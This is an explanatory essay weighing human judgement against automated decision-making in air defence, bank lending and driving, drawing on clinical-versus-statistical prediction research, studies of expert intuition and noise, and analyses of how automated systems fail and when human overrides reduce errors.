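# Human judgement against automated decisions in war, banking and driving

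## The argument and the evidence that could test it

Automated decision-making uses a rule or a computer model to decide cases that a person would otherwise decide. Banks use it to grant and refuse credit, trading firms to buy and sell shares, armed forces to identify incoming missiles, and car makers to control steering and braking. They do so mostly for speed, cost and consistency. Since at least the early 1970s, critics have objected that nobody can foresee the consequences when the stakes are high, and that human judgement and intuition should remain as a counterweight. Their opponents reply that people under pressure judge badly, and that a machine only needs to do better than those people.

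### Who decides, and who watches

In war, for example, a ship's air-defence system classifies an approaching aircraft as hostile, and the crew has a minute or two to fire. In banking, a bakery applies for a loan, and a scoring model uses its accounts and payment history to estimate its probability of default. In driving, a car waits to turn across traffic at a junction while a pedestrian stands at the kerb, looking at her phone.

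Judgement means a person weighing a particular case, including facts and values that no rule has listed. A loan officer uses judgement when she considers that a bakery's bad year came from roadworks outside the shop. This is soft information, which means things a lender learns about a borrower that are hard to put into numbers. Intuition is quick judgement that comes from recognising a pattern, without steps the person can state. A driver who waits because something about a pedestrian looks wrong is using intuition.

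An automated decision takes effect without a person deciding the case. For example, if the model scores the bakery too low, the system sends a refusal. With decision support, the loan officer sees the same score as a recommendation and formally makes the decision. If she accepts every score within ten seconds, though, the process is close to automation in practice. If she decides against the recommendation, that is an override.

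Engineers and military writers describe the person's position by reference to a "loop", the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting.

| | In the loop: a person approves each decision | On the loop: a person watches and may intervene | Out of the loop: no person takes part in the individual decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air defence | The system proposes a target and an officer orders the shot | The system fires unless an officer stops it | The system fires and nobody can stop that shot |
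| Bank loan | An officer signs each approval or refusal | The model decides and an officer can step in to stop or change a decision | The model decides and no officer looks |
| Car at a junction | The car proposes to turn and waits for the driver to confirm | The car turns while the driver watches the road, ready to brake | The car turns with nobody at the wheel |

Driving also has its own scale of automation. Level 2 systems steer and brake, but a driver must supervise. Level 4 systems drive without a driver within set conditions, such as certain streets or weather. A takeover is the moment when a driver must resume control.

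### The case for keeping people

Joseph Weizenbaum, the MIT computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, made the classic version of the argument in his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). He distinguished judgement from calculation, a logical process that can have only one outcome. He took the distinction partly from the political theorist Hannah Arendt. In *The Limits of Computation*, Berry (2023) points to a passage Weizenbaum quoted from her, in which she complained that policymakers calculated where they should have judged.

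Weizenbaum granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, some of which might be correct. He objected, in a passage that Berry (2024) quotes in *Judging Computation*, that computers would reach them "always and necessarily on bases no human being should be willing to accept". On this view, the limits on computers depend on what people ought to hand over to them. But Weizenbaum also wrote that people should not *now* give computers tasks that demand wisdom, because they do not *now* know how to make computers wise. So at least part of his case rests on a fact about machines that can change.

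Weizenbaum (1972) had made a more practical case four years earlier in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*. He began with Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics built on explicit theory, so a user who doubted a result could argue with the theory. The target-selection systems of the Vietnam War had no such theory. Teams of programmers had patched them together over years, and most of the programmers had moved on by the time anyone used the result. Officials then acted on rules that nobody knew explicitly. Nobody could safely change the rules either, because altering a system that no one understands will very probably break it. He borrowed a warning from Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), that people can criticise a machine's workings in principle but may understand them only long after the criticism would have been useful.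 Weizenbaum concluded that responsibility "has altogether evaporated" because nobody could say why a system had selected a target.

The appeal to intuition comes from elsewhere. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher, and his brother Stuart, an applied mathematician, argued in *Mind Over Machine* (1986) that experts normally act without rules. Stuart Dreyfus (2004), in *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, restated the model with a learner driver:

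- The novice changes gear when the speedometer reaches a set number, much as a computer follows a program.
- The advanced beginner also listens to the engine, which no list of features describes well.
- The competent driver, leaving a motorway on a curve, chooses what to attend to, weighs speed and road surface, and works out whether to brake.
- The proficient driver feels at once that the car is going too fast but still has to work out what to do.
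- The expert's foot simply lifts off the accelerator and presses the brake.

On this account, expertise is a very large store of situations, each with its own response. Stuart Dreyfus cites an estimate that an expert chess player has stored roughly 100,000 types of position. In an experiment he ran with colleagues, Julio Kaplan, an international master, added numbers read out at about one a second while playing chess at five seconds a move against a slightly weaker master, and more than held his own.

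This evidence comes from one player. It suggests that good fast chess needs little conscious calculation, but it does not show that intuition beats calculation. How experts decide is a separate question from who decides better. Bolander (2019), in *What do we loose when machines take the decisions?*, notes that IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 by computing 200 million moves a second. The Dreyfus model also has a limit that its admirers tend to overlook. Experts do what normally works, but Stuart Dreyfus acknowledges that they go back to calculating in unfamiliar situations. Those are the situations in which critics of automation most want a human, so the model supports them less than it seems to.

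Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum (2021), in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, worry more about the people who stop making decisions than about any single decision. They describe judgement in their article for managers, *What Humans Lose When We Let AI Decide* (MIT Sloan Management Review), as drawing on imagination, reflection and empathy as well as reasoning, which gives it a moral side that calculation lacks. If organisations replace judgement with calculation, people may come to treat "what is right?" as a question about which output is correct, and the change may be irreversible. Den Hond and Moser, in *Morality and Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, add that this could happen even if the output were free of error and bias, because people's decisions and their morality shape each other.

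### Arkin's reply

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, gave six reasons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* why a robot might one day behave better in battle than a soldier. It need not protect itself, so it can hold fire when identification is doubtful. It could carry better sensors. It need not feel fear or anger. It need not distort new information to fit what it expects, a habit that some analysts blame in part for the American warship *Vincennes* shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. It could combine more information in less time. It could also report crimes by the soldiers around it. His example, in ASIS International's *Are Robot Soldiers More Ethical than Humans?* (2008), is a robot pilot that spots a tank at the entrance to a cemetery where civilians have gathered, holds fire, and later attacks another tank in a more remote place.

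He had data for the human side from a US Army Surgeon General's office survey of soldiers and marines serving in Iraq, published in 2006. About 10% said they had mistreated noncombatants, by hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that noncombatants deserved dignity and respect, and 17% thought that all noncombatants should be treated as insurgents. About 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent person. Those with high anger levels were about twice as likely to report mistreating noncombatants.

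These are self-reports, which may well understate the worst conduct, and the 10% combines property damage with violence. Still, they make it hard to assume that human judgement in war is always that of a calm and decent officer. The survey cannot show how a robot would behave in the soldiers' place. Arkin compared real soldiers with a robot that nobody had built, and most of his reasons concern what designers could leave out or put in. He acknowledged that it was too early to tell whether the project would succeed, and his list of unsolved problems included telling combatants from civilians, which is most of what the cemetery example requires.

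Arkin and Weizenbaum both observed that technology distances people from those they attack. Weizenbaum wrote of the bomber pilot who never sees the village he burns. Arkin described drone operators in Nevada bombing Afghanistan and Iraq, and the "numbed killing" that distance makes possible. Weizenbaum concluded that technology lets people stop judging, whereas Arkin concluded that people cannot be relied on to judge well in war and that restraint should be built into the weapon.

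### Four claims inside one argument

The argument for human judgement bundles several claims, and any of them could be true while the others are false:

1. People see things about a case that the machine cannot.
2. Machine failures are harder to foresee than human ones.
3. A person placed over the machine catches its mistakes.
4. Someone must answer for the decision.

People can sometimes see a rare, decisive fact that the formula does not include. Psychologists call this a broken-leg cue, after the example of a formula that predicts a man will go to the cinema, although he has just broken his leg. The roadworks outside the bakery are such a cue. Nobody doubts that these facts exist, but it is unclear whether people who depart from the formula gain more by acting on real ones than they lose by acting on imagined ones. Lists of what computers cannot do are a poor guide, because they go out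 of date. Bolander ranked small talk as harder for machines than driving or chess three years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, which can make small talk.

Bolander describes a trade-off that affects how well programmers can foresee what a system will do. They can inspect and repair a system of explicit rules, but it learns little. A neural network, which adjusts millions of internal numbers to fit examples, learns flexibly but gives its makers less control. When Instagram's image filter blocked an Easter cake as unacceptable nudity, engineers could only train it on more labelled pictures, with no guarantee that this would work. One cause of such unexpected errors is distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was built on and those in which it is used. Another danger is common-mode failure, in which one fault makes many copies of a system fail in the same way at once. Weizenbaum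 gave an early example in which a single programming error destroyed 117 weather balloons simultaneously on 11 September 1971. It is unlikely that 117 people would have made the same mistake at the same moment, but people can share a prejudice or a panic, so the claim needs a comparison with human failures too.

The claim about supervision is the one on which most policy leans, and it is easy to state too loosely. Supervisors do catch errors. They also miss some, partly through automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it. And they sometimes override a machine that was right. Suppose the machine errs in a share *e* of cases, the supervisor catches a share *c* of those errors, and wrongly overturns a share *f* of the correct decisions. The error rate of the pair is then

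*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

and supervision helps only if *ec* is larger than (1 − *e*)*f*. Take a machine that errs once in 100 cases and a supervisor who catches four errors in five. If she also overturns one correct decision in 100, the error rate goes up, from 1% to about 1.2%. The better the machine, the less room she has for false alarms. The formula counts all errors as equally bad, which they seldom are: a naval officer might accept many needless delays to avoid shooting down one airliner.

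Answerability is a moral claim, so no performance data can settle it. Weizenbaum's objection would hold even if the machine had a perfect record, and so would den Hond and Moser's. But data can be used to estimate how many extra deaths or bad loans would result from requiring a human to decide, if people turn out to decide worse than the machine. Data can also be used to check whether the person who signs had the time and information to refuse. Weizenbaum already suspected in 1972 that policy makers were keeping up an illusion of deciding. Someone who signs without really deciding can be blamed for the decision but has not exercised any judgement. Arkin listed the clear assignment of responsibility among the problems he had yet to solve.

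### Compared with whom, and on what evidence

A machine should be judged against the person who would otherwise do the job, because neither can be perfect. If a bank switches off its model, a loan officer makes the decision, and a car without automation needs a human driver, who may be tired or drunk. Arkin applied this standard when he said that his robots would be imperfect but could still outperform soldiers. The ethics commission that the German government set up in 2016 also applied it, supporting automated cars on condition that they cause fewer accidents than human drivers.

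The person in the comparison has to be the one who would really decide, with the same cases and the same two minutes, not the best expert at leisure or the worst recruit. There are often three arrangements to compare: the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together. Bolander gives the example of a Danish program that monitors emergency calls and warns the call-taker of a possible cardiac arrest. It raises false alarms and misses real cases, yet call-takers detect more arrests with it than without it, though they also send a few extra ambulances. This is good evidence that the two together do better than the person alone, but it doesn't show how the program would do by itself.

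Vivid accidents cannot replace such comparisons. Ten crashes are alarming if the cars drove a million miles and reassuring if they drove a billion, and news reports rarely give the mileage. Successful rescues also mislead. Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who judged a missile warning to be false in 1983, was right, but one correct override does not show how often officers would dismiss a true warning. A record without failures can mislead too, because a system that fails once in 100 uses still has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 uses without a failure, and many military systems never face 300 real cases.

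Theory can explain why a failure should occur and under what conditions, but not how often it does. Experiments can isolate a cause by giving the same cases to people with and without the machine, but the participants usually know that nobody will die or go bankrupt. Records of systems in use show how often failures happen when the stakes are real. Their weakness is that people choose where to use the machine, and a bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. Investigations can reconstruct a single failure almost minute by minute, including what the operator saw and believed, but they begin only after something has gone wrong.

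## When human intuition can be trusted: theory

Psychologists have compared human judgement with formulas since the 1920s, mostly on predictions about people, such as whether a prisoner will break parole or a student will get good grades. The formulas have been at least as accurate nearly every time. Other psychologists have watched firefighters and nurses make excellent decisions in seconds without a formula. Both findings are sound because they concern different kinds of work.

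### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, set the terms of the debate in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). He separated collecting information from combining it. A psychiatrist may be the best person to notice that a patient is withdrawn. Someone must then combine that observation with the patient's age, history and test scores, either by judgement or by a fixed rule, and Meehl asked which method predicts better. In all of the roughly 20 studies available to him, the rule did at least as well as the professionals (Grove and Meehl, 1996, *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*).

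In the oldest study, the sociologist Ernest Burgess examined the records of 3,000 Illinois parolees in 1928. He listed 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and earlier employment, and gave each man a point for every favourable one. The computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025) reports in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 points offended again, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. Grove and Meehl report that prison psychiatrists predicted success slightly better than the tally did, but predicted failure far worse. Recht's figures for two of the psychiatrists differ a little, with the tally slightly ahead of the better one on success and level with the better one on failure. The psychiatrists were also undecided about many of the men, while the tally covered everyone.

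Extra information did not make the experts more accurate than an equation. In 1943 Theodore Sarbin compared college counsellors' predictions with those of an equation that used two numbers, an aptitude score and the student's school record. The counsellors had both numbers, plus further test scores, an eight-page form about the student's home and hobbies, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the equation's for women and less accurate for men.

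Another early study compared psychiatrists' predictions of how schizophrenic patients would respond to electroshock therapy with those of a scale that added up 30 items. Across all 343 patients, the scale was right about 81% of the time and the psychiatrists about 45%, according to Grove and Meehl's figures. Yet many of the 30 items were themselves psychiatric impressions of the patient, so psychiatrists made useful observations but combined them badly.

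Robyn Dawes, a psychologist then at the University of Oregon, showed how crude the formula can be. A linear model multiplies each fact *x* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ

In a "proper" linear model, a statistician chooses the weights that best predict the outcome. Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, argued that even models with equal weights beat intuition at predicting a number from other numbers. One of his examples predicts whether a couple is happy using only how often they have sex and how often they argue. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, recounts that in one set of data, all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they had sex, and 28 of 30 happy couples did the opposite. These samples are tiny, and the counting can influence the answer, as with a woman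 Harford mentions who decided to file for divorce after doing the sums.

Equal weights work because the facts are usually positively correlated, so someone who scores well on most of them ranks high under almost any weights. Weights fitted to one group of people also reflect patterns that happen to hold only in that group. Grove and Meehl note that if two clinics have very different patients, equal weights will usually do better in the second clinic than weights fitted in the first.

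Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000) made the largest count of these contests in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooling 136 studies of health and human behaviour. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. The team counted a study as a clear win if the gap was at least as large as that between 60% and 50% correct. The formula won 63 studies and the professionals won 8, with 65 too close to call. Other ways of analysing the data put the formula's share of clear wins between 33% and 47%. Aegisdottir and colleagues (2006) later analysed 48 predictions, with similar results. By Recht's account, 52% favoured the formula and 10% the professionals.

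The researchers found no field in which professionals do better, though they had hoped the eight exceptions would reveal one. The eight studies had nothing obvious in common, and Grove and Meehl attributed their results to chance and to the extra information that professionals had in most of the 136 studies. Neither training nor years of experience made much difference.

Still, almost half of the studies were near-ties, which favour the formula only because it is cheaper to run. The studies also provide little direct evidence about braking at a junction or identifying an aircraft. And Grove's team left out some studies in which professionals could decline to predict the hard cases. That kept the comparison fair, but those professionals were doing something similar to a reviewer who overrides a machine only when she feels sure.

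### Scatter between experts

Experts, unlike formulas, do not always give the same answer to the same case. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, calls this unwanted variation "noise" in their book *Noise* (2021). At an insurance company, they found that underwriters' premiums for the same invented customers typically differed by 55%, about five times what most of the staff and executives expected. In another study they cite, 208 criminal judges sentenced the same 16 invented offenders. The judges agreed unanimously on whether to impose prison in only three cases. In one case, a judge chose 15 years when the average sentence was 1.1 years.

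Scatter adds to error just as a consistent slant does:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

A loan officer who is right on average but typically misses by ten points either way does as badly, on this measure, as one who is always ten points too high. Errors in opposite directions do not cancel out, because an applicant refused by a strict officer gets no benefit from a lenient colleague. A bank can measure this noise without knowing the right answers by giving the same files to several officers who do not confer.

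Real cases show the same thing, though less clearly. Manchanda, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?*, studied more than 22,000 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas. In similar cases, a magistrate's rulings matched his or her own earlier ones 76% of the time, but matched another magistrate's only about 55% of the time. One pair disagreed in 94% of cases with a defendant aged 24 or under. The cases were similar in the court's data, so some of the disagreement may reflect facts that only the magistrate heard. Such facts cannot easily explain why magistrates agreed with themselves so much more than with each other.

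A person's inconsistency also makes their judgements less accurate. In 1970 Lewis Goldberg asked 29 clinicians to classify patients as psychotic or neurotic from 11 personality scores. He then built a formula for each clinician that imitated how that clinician used the scores. On new cases, nearly every formula was more accurate than the clinician it imitated. The formulas used no information that the clinicians lacked, so their advantage must have come from applying each clinician's own policy consistently. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, see no other plausible explanation.

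### What an average leaves out

Recht argues that Meehl's contest was rigged, in the sense that its scoring decided the winner. Put all cases with the same recorded facts into one group, and suppose that a share *q* of the group turns out badly. Anyone who sees only those facts has to give the whole group the same probability *p*. If the penalty for each prediction is the square of its distance from what happened (1 for a bad outcome, 0 for a good one), the group's average penalty is

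*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

This is smallest when *p* = *q*. The best prediction is therefore the group's own rate, which a formula estimates by counting. A person can beat the formula only by having information that the formula lacks, or when the count is too small or out of date.

The first of these exceptions, the broken-leg cue, comes from Meehl's book. Meehl accepted that clinicians can notice such things, but he wanted their judgements checked, and his book ends with the warning that "always the actuary will have the final word". If a psychologist often says that "this one is different", her colleagues can count how often she is right. If she does worse than the formula in those cases, they should ignore her, however sure she feels.

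The bail study suggests that the cues are common enough to matter. For each magistrate, Manchanda and colleagues looked for rulings that no good simple model of that magistrate could reproduce. These made up between 2% and 33% of rulings, depending on the magistrate. They read the hearing records for a sample of these rulings, and every one involved an error in the data, charges outside the county that the data did not include, or a detail of the case that the magistrate had mentioned but nobody had coded. So the magistrates were often responding to real facts about the case. The study did not test whether their exceptions led to better outcomes.

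Recht also has a moral objection. A doctor or judge may care about benefits that the score leaves out, and the person affected cares more about his own fate than about the average. Grove and Meehl answered an older version of this objection with an example of Russian roulette. A prisoner must choose between a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded and a revolver with five loaded. Even though he will play only once, he would be mad to ignore the odds. Their answer seems right about prediction, but it doesn't help anyone decide what the score should count, which is the stronger part of Recht's objection.

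### Experts who need no formula

Gary Klein began with people who have no time to use a formula. In the 1980s he and his colleagues interviewed the commanders of firefighting crews, expecting to hear that they compared two options under pressure. The commanders usually considered only one. Klein called the process recognition-primed decision-making:

1. The commander recognises the fire as a familiar type, and a plausible action comes to mind.
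2. She imagines carrying it out in this building.
3. If it would work, she acts.
4. If it has a flaw, she adjusts it, and if she cannot fix it she moves on to the next most plausible action.

In the second step, Klein's experts check their intuition, if only for a few seconds, unlike the expert driver in the Dreyfus brothers' model, whose foot moves without any such check.

Some nurses in intensive care for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood test came back positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers went through past cases with them and drew up a list of signs. Some were not yet in the medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the list, and it became training material for new staff.

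These studies are good evidence that intuition can hold real knowledge, but weaker evidence on whether it beats a formula. Researchers in Klein's field mostly identify experts by peer opinion, so they compare good commanders with mediocre ones. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that an experienced professional can outdo every novice and still lose to a simple model. The nurses' knowledge also ended up in a written list, which a hospital could in principle turn into a scoring rule.

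Gerd Gigerenzer, a German psychologist, defends a different human habit, ignoring most of the information. He argues that under uncertainty, when nobody knows the odds or even all the possible outcomes, a rule with two or three cues can predict as well as a complex model or better, because it leaves fewer quantities to estimate wrongly. With one type of rule, the fast-and-frugal tree, the user answers one question at a time and stops at the first decisive answer. A lender might check whether an applicant has missed a payment this year, then whether the business made a profit, and look at nothing else. Manchanda and colleagues cite work by Gigerenzer and a co-author in which simple rules perform about as well as complex statistical methods in medicine. They also cite a British study that described judges' bail decisions with a few cues in a fixed order.

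This argument for simple rules supports intuition less than it may seem to. Dawes's equal-weight models succeed for much the same reason, and a computer can follow a three-question rule more reliably than a tired official can. Gigerenzer gives banks and armies a reason to distrust complicated models, but they could respond by automating a simple one.

### Two conditions

By the 2000s most researchers agreed that expertise is real but, as Larrick and Feiler put it in *Expertise in Decision Making*, "emerges only under specifiable conditions". The best-known statement of those conditions came from two people who had expected to quarrel. Kahneman had spent much of his career on the errors of intuition and Klein on its successes. After several years of trying to find where they differed, Kahneman and Klein agreed that intuition is trustworthy when

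- the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues, meaning signs that have a stable relationship with what happens next, and
- the person has had enough practice to learn them, with feedback that is quick and clear.

Kahneman and Klein trust a fire commander's hunch that a floor will collapse, because a burning building gives signs beforehand. They distrust a trader's hunch about a stock, because traders would already have acted on any usable public signs of where its price will go. An environment can be regular and still uncertain. They class poker and warfare as regular because better moves improve the chances of success, even though those moves often fail.

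Feedback can also mislead. In the early twentieth century, one physician was admired for sensing which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so he was infecting them himself.

Confidence does not make intuition reliable when these conditions are missing. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman interviewed candidates for officer training and felt that he could see how each would perform in combat. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but the feeling persisted. People can also be expert in some parts of their work and not in others. An auditor may be excellent with unpaid invoices but poor at spotting signs of fraud, and it is hard for her or anyone else to tell where her skill ends.

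Even when the two conditions hold and a person has real skill, a machine may do better. Kahneman and Klein expect algorithms to do clearly better in two different situations. The first is when the cues are weak, because people miss weak patterns and use them inconsistently. The second is when the work is so predictable that people err mainly through occasional lapses of attention, as with automatic transport systems at airports. That leaves people strongest in between, where the cues are good but nobody has put them into a form that a machine can use.

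### Drivers, loan officers and nuclear warnings

An ordinary driver on a familiar road meets both conditions for most of what she does. Engineers design roads to be regular, she has had years of practice, and the car responds at once to the wheel and brake. She gets much poorer feedback about danger. Following too closely causes no harm on almost every trip, so she can mistake a bad habit for skill. Long stretches of motorway are also so predictable that lapses of attention become the main danger. Her intuition is mostly sound, but an automated system without such lapses could still have fewer accidents.

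In a rare emergency, a driver faces a regular environment but has had little or no practice in it. When a tyre bursts at 110 km/h, the physics is the same every time, and a test driver could learn the right response by repetition, but most people experience this once or never. Kahneman and Klein give the similar example of firefighters whose years of house fires have not prepared them for a skyscraper that has lost the heat shielding on its supports. Klein's commanders had learned partly from virtual experience, so simulators might give drivers some of the practice they lack, although few drivers ever use one.

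A loan officer is in a worse position to develop reliable intuition. Kahneman and Klein single out personal loans as a task that algorithms should take over, because few borrowers default and the warning signs are weak. They say the change has made decisions faster, cheaper and fairer, but they cite no study for this. The officer's feedback is also slow and incomplete. A loan she approves today may fail in two years, after she has forgotten why she approved it, and she never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid. If she refuses every bakery because she distrusts them, she can't discover that she was wrong. A formula fitted to approved loans also lacks data on refused applicants, but it can draw on many thousands of repayment records, far more than she can remember. Her best chance of beating it is to use soft information, which may include real broken-leg cues.

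An officer watching for a nuclear attack gets almost no useful feedback, because every warning of a missile attack so far has been false. Someone who had dismissed all of them would have a perfect record and might still be unable to recognise a real attack. Practice can teach him how his sensors misbehave, which is a real skill but only part of the expertise he needs. A formula has the same problem, since Kahneman and Klein say that an algorithm needs a body of similar cases and a reliable measure of the outcome, and there are no real attacks to supply either. Any good argument for keeping the officer has to rest on something other than trained intuition, such as the consequences of each kind of mistake.

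### When overrides pay

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer checks all 1,000, corrects 30 of the 50 errors and overturns 38 of the 950 correct decisions.

| | Machine alone | Machine and reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Machine errors left standing | 50 | 20 |
| Right decisions overturned | 0 | 38 |
| Total errors | 50 | 58 |
| Cost if a missed machine error costs 10 and a wrongful override costs 1 | 500 | 238 |

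She catches 60% of the errors and overturns only 4% of the right decisions, yet total errors rise from 50 to 58. Judging by those two percentages, most managers would probably be pleased with her.

To find the break-even point, let *f* be the share of right decisions that she overturns. She removes 30 errors and adds 950*f*, so she breaks even when

950*f* = 30, or *f* = 30/950 ≈ 3.2%

At 4% she is just on the wrong side.

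The answer reverses if a missed machine error does ten times as much harm as a wrongful override. The machine alone then causes 500 units of harm. With the reviewer, the 20 missed errors cause 200 units and the 38 wrongful overrides cause 38, for a total of 238. Her decisions are the same as before, but they now cut the harm by more than half. Her break-even rate rises tenfold, to 300/950 or about 32%, so she could overturn nearly a third of the machine's right decisions and still reduce the total harm.

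Meehl's scorekeeping is a simpler way to run the same test. The reviewer overrode the machine 68 times and was right 30 times, or 44%. If all errors are equally bad, more than half of her overrides must be right for them to help overall. If a missed machine error is *k* times as bad as a wrongful override, the share that must be right falls to 1/(*k* + 1), or about 9% when *k* is ten. An organisation that logs its overrides and later learns the outcomes can check whether they meet this threshold. Pooled experiments on people working with AI address much the same question.

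The value of *k* is often open to dispute, and a wrongful override can also cost more than a missed error. If a reviewer wrongly turns a refusal into an approval, the bank may lose the whole loan, but if a mistaken refusal stands, it loses only the profit. If the wrongful override costs ten times as much as the missed error, the same reviewer raises the total cost from 50 units to 400. The refused applicant might well rank these costs differently from the bank.

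For the nuclear officer, one side can argue that acting on a false alarm would start an unintended war, so *k* is enormous and almost any override is worthwhile. That argument doesn't depend on trusting his intuition, or strictly on having an officer at all, because a designer who weighs the harms the same way could make the machine require much stronger evidence before it treats a warning as real. The officer adds something only if he can tell some false alarms from true ones when the machine cannot, or if the designer has misjudged the harms.

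## How automated decisions fail and why supervisors miss it: theory

Whether a reviewer's overrides improve outcomes depends partly on the kind of mistake the machine makes. If a bakery asks to borrow £40,000 and the system offers £4 million, the reviewer will probably notice. Other errors look ordinary one at a time, or cause harm before she can react.

### What "unpredictable" means

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016) that a complex automated system may behave predictably and safely in most conditions. He considers critics' frequent description of such systems as unpredictable a common misunderstanding. However, he argues that nobody can check every condition, so users don't know exactly where a system will stop working. Thirty conditions that can each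 be on or off (rain or no rain, radar jammed or clear) make just over a billion combinations. At one test a second, checking them all would take 34 years.

Some failures go undetected because nobody checks for them, even though the conditions that trigger them are well known. Scharre cites a retired general's account of eight American F-22 fighters whose onboard computers all shut down as they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The air force nearly lost the aircraft. Everyone knew where the date line was, but the tests had not revealed what the software would do there.

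Other failures are hard to imagine beforehand. Scharre describes an experiment with neural networks that could recognise objects about as well as people can. The networks also labelled patterns of static and wavy lines as animals, with more than 99.6% confidence. A person would never make that mistake, so a tester would be unlikely to think of checking for it. Engineers now know about such images and can test for them, so a team that fails to check for this once unforeseeable failure is being careless.

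More testing can reduce unexamined failures, but only up to a point. Scharre gives an industry average of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing has sometimes cut to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at those lower rates, the F-35 fighter's 20 million lines of code would contain 2,000 to 10,000 errors, though most may never matter. Designers can only limit the harm from failures that nobody has imagined. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a system could do before a person corrects it.

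### Conditions that change

Distribution shift can ruin a system's accuracy without any fault in the software. Suppose a car's detector misses 2% of pedestrians by day and 20% at night. Its makers test it on a sample in which 95% of the pedestrians appear in daylight, and find that it misses

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

A taxi company then runs the car through the winter, when half of its encounters with pedestrians happen after dark:

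0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 20% = 11%

The detector now misses almost four times as many people, although nobody has changed a line of code.

The meaning of the evidence can change too. A bank's model may have learned that bakeries with high sales repay their loans. If the price of flour and gas then doubles, a bakery may have high sales and still lose money on every loaf. The model's confidence score is little help in detecting this, because it reflects the old pattern.

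People also fail in new conditions, like the firefighters whose years of house fires had not prepared them for a damaged skyscraper. But a person may notice that something is odd and slow down. Scharre argued in 2016 that automated systems cannot step outside their instructions in this way. This described most software at the time fairly, but it fits current AI less well. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, suggested that language models can already consider context and what is at stake. Experiments are needed to find out whether they do so reliably in situations unlike any in their training.

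### Targets that stand in for the real aim

A system can also do exactly what its designers asked and still produce bad decisions. A bank wants borrowers who will repay over ten years, but it cannot wait ten years for data, so it trains its model to predict missed payments in the first twelve months. Borrowers whose loans have low payments in the first year look safe, so the model approves more of them, and some miss payments when the amounts rise in the second year.

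Selection makes this worse. Suppose an applicant's score is the sum of true quality and an unrelated error, both bell-shaped and equally spread out. An applicant who scores 20 points above average is then expected to be only 10 points better than average, and one who scores 40 points above is expected to be only 20 points better. The more selective the bank is, the further its chosen applicants fall short of their scores, on average. Applicants who learn what raises their scores can widen the gap on purpose, and an enemy can similarly exploit a weapon whose behaviour is predictable.

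Human organisations make this mistake as well. American commanders in Vietnam measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which gave units a reason to inflate the count. A person can sometimes see that a target has become absurd and ignore it, which ordinary software can't do. But a reviewer whose bonus depends on first-year repayments has little reason to question a model that maximises them.

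### Many copies of one mistake

Scharre compares weapons that could carry the same faulty radar-seeking software. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that a person has chosen. The Harpy, a drone that destroys itself in the attack, can circle for more than two and a half hours and choose its own radar to attack. A faulty Harpy has more time to find a wrong target, but can hit only one. A reusable autonomous drone, which was hypothetical when Scharre wrote, could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of missiles. If a military owned a thousand of these drones, they would probably all have the fault.

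Suppose 100 air-defence batteries each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day. They could fail independently, or they could be exact copies that always fail together.

| | Independent batteries | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures a day | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of a day without any failure | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all 100 fail on the same day | practically zero | 1% |

The average accuracy is identical, but the copies have more trouble-free days. An official who counts those days would prefer the copies until the day they all fail and leave the country without air defence.

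Most real cases fall between these extremes. Suppose *n* decision-makers each estimate the same quantity, such as next year's default rate. Their errors average zero and have standard deviation *s*, and any two errors have correlation *r*. The variance of the sum of the errors contains *n* terms of size *s*² and *n*(*n* − 1) terms of size *rs*². Dividing by *n*² gives the variance of the average error:

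*s*²(*r* + (1 − *r*)/*n*)

With 100 decision-makers and *r* = 0, the standard deviation of the average error is 0.10*s*. With *r* = 0.5, it is about 0.71*s*, roughly the same as for two independent decision-makers. Adding another thousand with the same *r* would barely reduce it.

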